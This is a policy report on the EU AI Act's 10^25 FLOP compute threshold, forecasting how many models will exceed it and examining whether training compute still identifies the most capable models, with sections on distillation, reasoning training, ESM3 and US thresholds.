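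The only public indication of how many models the Act covers is for general-purpose models as a whole, whose providers must publish a summary of their training content. AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, searched for these summaries just after enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) suggests a total of about 59 models, if each summary covers one model. This estimate excludes older models that have until 2027 to comply, and it does not separate models with systemic risk from the rest.

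### Why the count rises faster and faster

As training compute grows, more new models exceed a fixed threshold each year, even if developers don't release more models overall. By Kumar and Manning's count, developers released 5 models in 2023 with training compute within half an order of magnitude of the largest to date, 11 within one order and 17 within one and a half.

Suppose that pattern repeated every year, with the same number of releases, while the largest run grew about threefold (half an order of magnitude) a year. If a fixed threshold started half an order of magnitude below the largest run, 5 new models would exceed it in the first year, 11 in the second and 17 in the third. The cumulative total would be 5, then 16, then 33.

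In practice the number of releases has grown as well. Epoch AI counts notable models, which are those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive or historically important. The number with known training compute has risen by about 18% a year since 2010. But the acceleration cannot continue indefinitely. Once nearly every new notable model is above the threshold, the number added each year can grow only as fast as the number of notable models released each year.

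### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast how much compute the industry will have, then divide it among models of different sizes. They proceed in four steps:

1. Total compute for AI grows by a median of 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two figures: 6.3 times, the historical growth of training compute in Epoch AI's database, and 3.4 times, from an earlier analysis of chip supply, which they give three times the weight.
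2. Training of released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. The largest model of the year takes a share of the training compute that is usually between 5% and 50%.
4. Models in each tenfold band of size together receive about ten times as much compute as those in the band below, as they did from 2017 to 2023.

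The simulation then fills each band with models until the band's compute runs out. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
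| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, multiplying by 1.7 in 2026 and by 1.4 in 2028.

The fourth step largely explains these numbers. A band with models ten times as large gets ten times the compute, but each model also uses ten times as much, so every band has about the same number of models, which in this forecast is about 15 a year. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP each year is therefore roughly 15 for each order of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run. At that rate, 48 new models in 2028 correspond to a largest run a little above 10^28 FLOP, which fits the last row of the table.

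Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they derived their assumptions from data that included those years. The 2024 figure is a somewhat better test because they left that year out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest run in advance.

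### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates the size of that run from the money invested in the computing cluster, the chips' performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then estimates how other models compare with it from the total number of notable models each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of model sizes. Epoch AI draws each year's models from this distribution and counts those above a given threshold.

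It varies three of the inputs to produce three scenarios. The last row gives the cumulative number of models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
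| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. The range for the start of 2027 is already about 10 to 80.

Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all this training. Its first projection required too much, so Epoch AI lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster in 2030 by a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The table shows the revised figures. Training would still draw about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected about 100 gigawatts for all AI worldwide by 2030, so the figure of 528 models is best read as an upper limit.

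The method did reasonably well when Epoch AI applied it to past data. Across four thresholds, its forecasts were off by an average of 5 new models a year when made two years ahead and 8.5 when made five years ahead.

### What each forecast counts as a model

The headline figures of 165 and 235 differ mainly because they are for different thresholds and dates. Kumar and Manning's 165 is for 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's 235 is for 10^26 FLOP about a year later. At the same threshold and date, the forecasts are closer. For 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 and Epoch AI's is about 30. By the end of 2027, the figures are 47 and 80. The gap widens partly because Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run will keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, while Kumar and Manning assume that a smaller share of compute will go to training from 2027.

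Epoch AI's forecast counts only distinct training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The Commission similarly treats everything a provider builds on the same pretraining run as one model. Kumar and Manning count released models as they appear in Epoch AI's database and leave out versions adapted by other companies. The list of 33 sometimes counts related models separately. It has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on the list.

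None of these counts matches the legal category exactly. Some of the models are available only outside the EU, for example in China, and the Act would not apply to them. But the Act can cover heavily retrained versions of someone else's model and, as Andrš argues, models kept for internal use, which outsiders may not know about.

Both forecasts rely on notable models, so they miss others. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the largest training run, the true number of models could be at least four times its projection. It bases this on the 10^23 FLOP threshold, where it knew of at least 324 models, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate.

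The problem should be smaller at 10^25. A model also counts as notable if it cost more than $1 million to train, and Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. Even if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, such a run will still cost about $1.4 million in 2028. Missing information about compute is therefore likely to cause more error than the definition of "notable".

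### The forecasts and the evidence from 2026

The forecasts for the 10^25 FLOP threshold seem roughly right so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 45 models by the end of 2025, and extrapolating from the pace of Epoch AI's list in early 2025 gives about 42. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, which fits the forecast of 32 new ones in 2026.

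AIAL's count of 59 general-purpose models also fits Kumar and Manning's medians, which imply 28 models above 10^25 for the same twelve months. If developers release about as many models in each tenfold band of training compute, half of AIAL's 59, or about 30, would be above 10^25. The comparison is loose because AIAL looked only for models on the EU market and may have missed some.

The forecasts for higher thresholds look somewhat high. Kumar and Manning expected two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval that includes zero. The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below that level by less than the estimate's margin of error. Anthropic, one of the most prolific developers on the list, disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes totals of 24 or 30 models above 10^26 less likely. The total could be closer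 to the ten models in Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

Slower growth in the largest training runs would not greatly reduce the number of models above 10^25. If the compute of the largest run grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year after Astra, as it did between Grok 4 and Astra, the rule of 15 models per order of magnitude would give about 37 new models in 2028 instead of 48, and a total of about 145 instead of 165.

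The number of models per band is less certain, because it depends on how much compute developers have and how evenly they spread it. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth would require the share of capacity used for AI training, inference and research to rise about 1.6-fold every year, which cannot go on for long. Their median for 2028 may therefore be a little high, but a total below 100 would require a sharp fall in the number of new large models.

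### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would meet a relative threshold, which applies to every model within a set distance of the largest to date. The table gives their median forecasts of new models per year from 2025 to 2028.

| Distance below the largest run | New models per year |
|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude (about a third of its compute) | 6 to 8 |
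| One order of magnitude (a tenth) | 14 to 16 |
| One and a half orders of magnitude (about 3%) | 20 to 24 |

With Astra as the largest training run, a threshold one order of magnitude below it would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the EU's fixed threshold. It would cover around 15 new models in 2028, compared with 48 for the EU's.

These numbers are stable largely because Kumar and Manning distribute compute relative to the largest run in the same way every year. Actual counts have varied more. There were 7 new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and the 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35. Still, the yearly counts show no upward trend, whereas the number of models above a fixed threshold rises every year.

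### The workload for the AI Office

In a parliamentary reply, Commissioner Virkkunen said that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower number for the unit that evaluates models. The two figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting staff.

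The unit had 36 people, about one for every model on Epoch AI's list. If it does not grow, by Kumar and Manning's medians there will be about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028, or more than eight at the top of their range. The 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for 2030 would bring the ratio back to about one.

Cumulative totals somewhat overstate the AI Office's workload, because companies retire old models. The number of new models each year is a better guide to how many notifications to expect. In the median projection, one model would cross the threshold every 11 days in 2026 and about every week in 2028. The AI Office has to check each notification and decide how closely to examine the provider's safety work. A team this size could not thoroughly evaluate every model.

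The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. Twelve developers account for the 33 models on the list, and three of those developers account for 19. Regulators can do much of their supervision at company level, since a company tends to use similar safety procedures for all its models. The European Commission calls its dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

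These dialogues depend on cooperation, however. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The AI Office has since gained the power to demand information. It has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels could reveal models that providers have not notified, but they will also add to the number of cases.

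A low threshold also creates less useful work, because the Commission must assess every claim that a model above it is not among the most advanced. Such claims are likely to become more common as the largest training runs move further above 10^25 FLOP. The time staff spend on models far behind the frontier leaves them less for the few models near it. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either expand their capacity and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules.

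## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

As far as outsiders can tell, the 10^25 FLOP threshold still covers the most capable models, but it is a poor guide to which models are just behind them. Some models that were probably trained with less compute than the threshold have come within a few months of the best, while others trained with more were never close. Developers can now raise a model's capability in several ways that add little or nothing to its training compute.

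### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. Compute rises with capability and cost, and developers know it before training starts. Capability tests and risk estimates track danger more closely but are possible only once the model exists, and user numbers become available even later. Benchmark scores are also easier to game than compute. A company could lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but it cannot cut compute without losing capability if its training methods stay the same.

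Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it triggers should be. A crude measure can justify notification, testing and a few precautions that the company may later drop, but test results should determine any further safeguards. They note that the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although size alone does not show that a platform does harm.

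A compute threshold can include a model that poses little risk, which wastes the provider's and the regulator's time, or miss one that poses a serious risk. Raising the threshold makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

How often a compute threshold misclassifies models also depends on whether capability is judged by a relative or an absolute standard. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models, but many dangers do not depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. Some objections to compute thresholds are serious under one standard and weak under the other.

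### Better methods reduce the compute needed

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed all the models on a single capability scale and assumed that capability depends on compute and methods as follows:

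capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

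At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP using only 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months (1 ÷ log₁₀(6) years). At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the chips would cost $700,000 instead of $7 million.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because k differs between the Llama generations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress directly by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. For runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

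| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, runs of 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 times | 44 months |
| Older estimate | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 times | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50 times | 7 months |

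At least one real model fits the faster estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model released fourteen months after GPT-4, scores 125.5 and was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between them, so DeepSeek-V2 may be somewhat weaker or stronger than GPT-4.

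The best reply to this objection is that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one by one from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. The improvements they tested and others from the literature together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at that scale.

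Much of the rest seems to come from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that this switch and a better balance between model size and data explain 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

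This makes it less likely that a developer could copy a frontier model with very little compute, but it is less reassuring at 10^24 FLOP, which is far above the scale of these experiments and only a tenth of the threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If that factor grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, it is already about 3.1 at 10^24, so a developer just below the threshold would get most of the benefit.

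The effect of better training methods on the EU's threshold depends on whether models are judged against each other or against a fixed level of capability. The Act defines capability relative to the most advanced models, so better methods cause the threshold to miss models only if one company has methods that others lack. If every developer adopts the same improvements, those with more compute stay ahead, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that matches last year's leaders is still not among the most advanced. Under an absolute standard, the threshold misses more models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability had fallen sixfold a year since March 2023, matching GPT-4 would now take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. If it had fallen threefold a year, matching GPT-4 would take 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

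### Reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation

In a critique of compute-based rules, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which received additional training in step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The writers judge that using the same amount of compute for extra pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

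The comparison relies on their best guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post on measuring capabilities, supports this guess by listing the same pretraining loss for both models, about 0.904. GPT-4.5's better pretraining did not make up for its lack of reasoning training. The summary lists a lower loss for GPT-4.5 than for the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against about 0.902), yet GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scores 149.

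The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much more pretraining compute it would have taken to match o1's improvement over GPT-4o. On their scale, GPT-4o is at 1.77 and o1 is at 2.28. With their average k, pretraining alone would have needed about 21 times as much compute to produce that increase. The k values for individual Llama generations give a range of 13 to 70 times. A regulator who counts training operations sees an increase of less than 10%. Part of the improvement comes from o1 thinking longer when it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

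The base model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero is known. R1-Zero solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 training steps. According to the joint critique, this additional training took about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute.

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can misclassify models in both directions. A developer can use reinforcement learning to reach frontier capability with less compute than that, and a model with a lot of pretraining and little reasoning training can exceed the threshold without being among the best. Because the Act counts every operation equally, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

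In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining, that later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and that providers would otherwise have to recalculate the total every time someone fine-tuned the model. They cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower. Reasoning training has since made the 1% figure obsolete. The EU's rule handles this change better because it counts post-training compute.

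Counting post-training compute will also make the objection less serious over time. Reasoning training was extremely productive partly because developers had done so little of it, but they have been increasing it quickly. As it becomes a large part of total training compute, models that depend on it will need more compute. Reasoning training also works only on a strong pretrained model, which itself takes a lot of compute to produce.

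Pretraining is still improving. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws based on pretraining scale might rely on an approach that was "hitting a wall". Late in 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most techniques other than pretraining only harness the intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict data (Pachocki, 2026).

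That is good evidence that pretraining matters but weaker evidence that compute does. The largest known training run grew less than twofold between July 2025 and September 2026, so better methods and data may explain much of the faster fall in loss. Similarly, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, but the compute of the largest runs did not start growing faster at that time. Epoch AI links the faster rise in scores to the rise of reasoning models.

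### Compute that the total leaves out

Developers can also use compute to improve a model without adding it to that model's total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI and its coauthors. If a modern language model achieved the same ratio, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a student with nearly the same capability for 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. DistilBERT was much simpler than modern models, so that ratio may be too optimistic today. But distillation is common at the frontier; Meta, for example, used Llama 4 Behemoth to train its two smaller Llama 4 models.

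Synthetic data moves capability between models in a similar way. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on material from GPT-4o. Generating that material took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4, an unusually high ratio. Phi-4 scores 130.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the versions of GPT-4o, which score between 128 and 130.

The EU, unlike the US executive order, counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but this count reflects only part of what the data contributes. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments, including tasks, tools and grading criteria. A small amount of compute used to design good exercises can make later training much more productive.

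The third gap concerns reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate and assess millions of answers to build a good reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to such models and a "universal verifier". The Commission does not count the compute used to train these auxiliary models, so two companies could report the same training compute after using very different amounts in total.

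These gaps only lower a model's compute total, so they can make a threshold miss a model but not include one wrongly. The missed model will usually be less capable than the leading ones, because a distilled student rarely outperforms its teacher, and the teacher's own training compute puts it above the threshold. The gaps therefore matter little to a regulator who wants to know which company leads. They matter more to a regulator concerned about how widely a dangerous capability spreads, because students are cheaper to run and some developers publish them for anyone to download.

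Counting the teacher's compute in full would put a tiny model distilled from a frontier model over the threshold, however little it could do. Researchers don't know how much each kind of compute contributes to capability, or how the kinds interact, so there is no obvious fraction to count instead.

### Tools and longer thinking after training

A trained model becomes more useful when a company connects it to other software. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model read files and run programs, which makes it much better at programming without further training. In the critique's comparison, o3 does substantially better with tools than without them. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also improves results on difficult problems, and whoever runs the model pays for the extra computation.

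A model that was harmless on release can become dangerous later, when someone builds better tools for it, even though its training compute stays the same. A compute threshold can miss such a model, and lowering the threshold would help only by chance.

Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should look for these capabilities in the tests that follow the compute filter. Evaluators can give a model tools and plenty of time to reason, since the risks that matter are those of its most capable version. They also note that some enhancements work better on larger models. If so, tools improve the leading models at least as much as the others, and the ranking changes little. That preserves the relative standard, but models below the threshold would still not reach the testing stage.

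### Specialised models and the case of ESM3

Specialised models can outperform much larger general ones at their own task. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that mark out objects in images, which is useful for damage assessment and military targeting. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is weak evidence about systemic risk, but small specialised models could also outperform larger general ones at more dangerous tasks.

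The most detailed case concerns ESM3, a model for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Its developers used it to create a new fluorescent protein. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and that the model's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

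They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They reason that making several steps easier raises the chance of success even if ESM3 cannot carry out the whole chain. They admit that their judgements are subjective, that no experiment has confirmed them, and that their seven steps combine obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into one. Other researchers think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

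Even if Qureshi and colleagues are right about the danger, ESM3 may not qualify as a model with systemic risk, because only general-purpose models can. The Commission's criterion for generality refers to models that generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. They reply that ESM3 performs many different tasks within biology and has more than a billion parameters, which the Act's preamble treats as a sign of generality. The Act also mentions biological sequences among its criteria for designation. The Commission could therefore interpret generality more broadly and designate ESM3 despite its low compute.

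They would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines at the same time. Legislators could also allow designation of models that are not general-purpose, or add biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with military uses.

Qureshi and colleagues wrongly attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone, and this error affects the argument. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the paper by ESM3's developers, gives that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The website of EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, does too. The smallest version would have to process about 12 trillion tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP, which would mean repeating its 771 billion unique tokens more than 15 times. It is probably below both EU thresholds.

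The version that is easiest to misuse is therefore the open one, which was trained with less compute. The larger versions are available only through the company's service, which filters requests. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that the company removed virus data from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. Removing this data should reduce the danger, but it doesn't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by training the model further.

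Compute thresholds miss models such as ESM3, but lowering them would not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all, because there is little research on scaling laws for biological models and data quality matters more. Specialised biological tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. The US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 exceeds it about tenfold, but the open version probably does not exceed it.

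### How well 10^25 FLOP sorts real models

As a rough test of the threshold, the table compares 11 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, with the best score at the time of each model's release. The compute figures are developers' or outside estimates, except for Qwen3 Thinking, Alibaba's reasoning model from July 2025, whose figure is calculated here. The model's full name, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, indicates 22 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens, the largest dataset in the Commission's examples, would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

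| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Index score | Compared with best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 125.8 | 7.2 ahead |
| Mistral Large, February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 120.9 | 4.9 behind |
| Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | 119.1 | 8.1 behind |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | 125.5 | 1.8 behind |
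| Qwen2 72B, June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | 125.3 | 7.0 behind |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 127.7 | 4.6 behind |
| Qwen2.5 72B, September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 129.3 | 7.2 behind |
| Mistral Large 2, November 2024 version | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 128.3 | 8.2 behind |
| Grok 3, early 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | 138.7 | 3.6 behind |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | 147.4 | 1.3 behind |
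| Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^24, pretraining only | Probably not | 145.3 | 3.5 behind |

GPT-4 was clearly ahead of everything before it, so the threshold worked well for the model that lawmakers had in mind. Among the later models, those above the threshold were on average 4.5 points behind the best, compared with 5.5 points for those below it. This one-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty of many individual scores, which is often ten points or more. For these ten models, whether a model was above or below 10^25 FLOP is almost no help in predicting how close it was to the frontier.

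The sample is unrepresentative because it includes only models whose compute outsiders can estimate reasonably well, which leaves out most of the top-scoring models. As of December 2025, the top 12 models on the index all came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies behind 21 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. If those 12 models are also above the threshold, as seems likely, including them would make the threshold look considerably better at identifying the most capable models.

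Qwen3 Thinking is the clearest sign that the threshold misses capable models. It trailed the best score on the index by 3.5 points, or about three months of progress, given that the best score rose by about 12 points in the 11 months to November 2025. It also scored higher than Grok 3, whose training took far more compute. However, Alibaba may have used enough reinforcement learning to bring the total above 10^25 FLOP, although this would have taken more compute than pretraining. The index also relies heavily on mathematics and reasoning tests, where reinforcement learning helps most. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks cover only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

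Models that the threshold wrongly captures are easier to find. Mistral Large is barely above the threshold and scored lower than GPT-4, which was almost a year older. The growth of the largest training runs creates many more such cases, since a new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP now uses about 1% as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Better methods add to this error because they also improve the leading models, which raises the standard a model must meet to count as one of the most advanced under the Act's relative definition.

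Some frontier models are closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than the largest training runs suggest. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a tenfold saving in compute would put equally capable models below the threshold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, developers could achieve that saving in about 15 months. backslashN considers this bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because developers outside the monitoring may soon have enough compute to matter. The leading developers will probably have more capable models by then, so the threshold could still identify those while missing models as capable as today's best.

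Under EU law, a provider can contest the presumption if the threshold wrongly covers its model, but nobody has to report a model that the threshold misses.

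## How could the EU threshold be changed, and what could replace it?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can add capability tests in the same way. As of early December 2026 it had apparently done neither. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, would exempt many older models from the stricter rules, but also some of the models that led the field in 2026. Other measures can identify leading models better than compute, but most are harder to apply before training or easier to manipulate.

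### The Commission's power under Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission itself writes that it "must adjust" the threshold when technological developments require it. The Act gives two examples of such developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more developers pass 10^25 FLOP without coming near the frontier.

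The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. It first consults experts from the member states. Once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority of national governments. Neither can rewrite it. If neither objects, the new threshold can apply three to six months after the Commission adopts it. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power to change the threshold this way.

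The same article lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and a separate provision lets it update the Annex XIII criteria for designating individual models. None of these powers lets the Commission classify companies instead of models, which would need new legislation.

Article 51(3) sets no timetable, and no draft act to change the threshold appears to be public. The study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre helps with counting operations, but choosing a new threshold also requires evidence of how capable recent models are at each level of compute. The Commission should be collecting some of that evidence from providers' notifications. It can also consult the Scientific Panel, whose tasks under the Act include advising the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models.

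Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and they include nearly all of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If the Commission raised the threshold before then, many providers would never have to do the additional safety work for models that are now well behind the frontier.

### The thresholds in US law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California then used the same number in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

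| | EU AI Act | 2023 executive order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Type of operation | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Includes post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes generating private synthetic data | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Heavier duties for large companies | No | No | Yes, above $500 million in annual revenue |
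| Status | In force | Revoked | In force |

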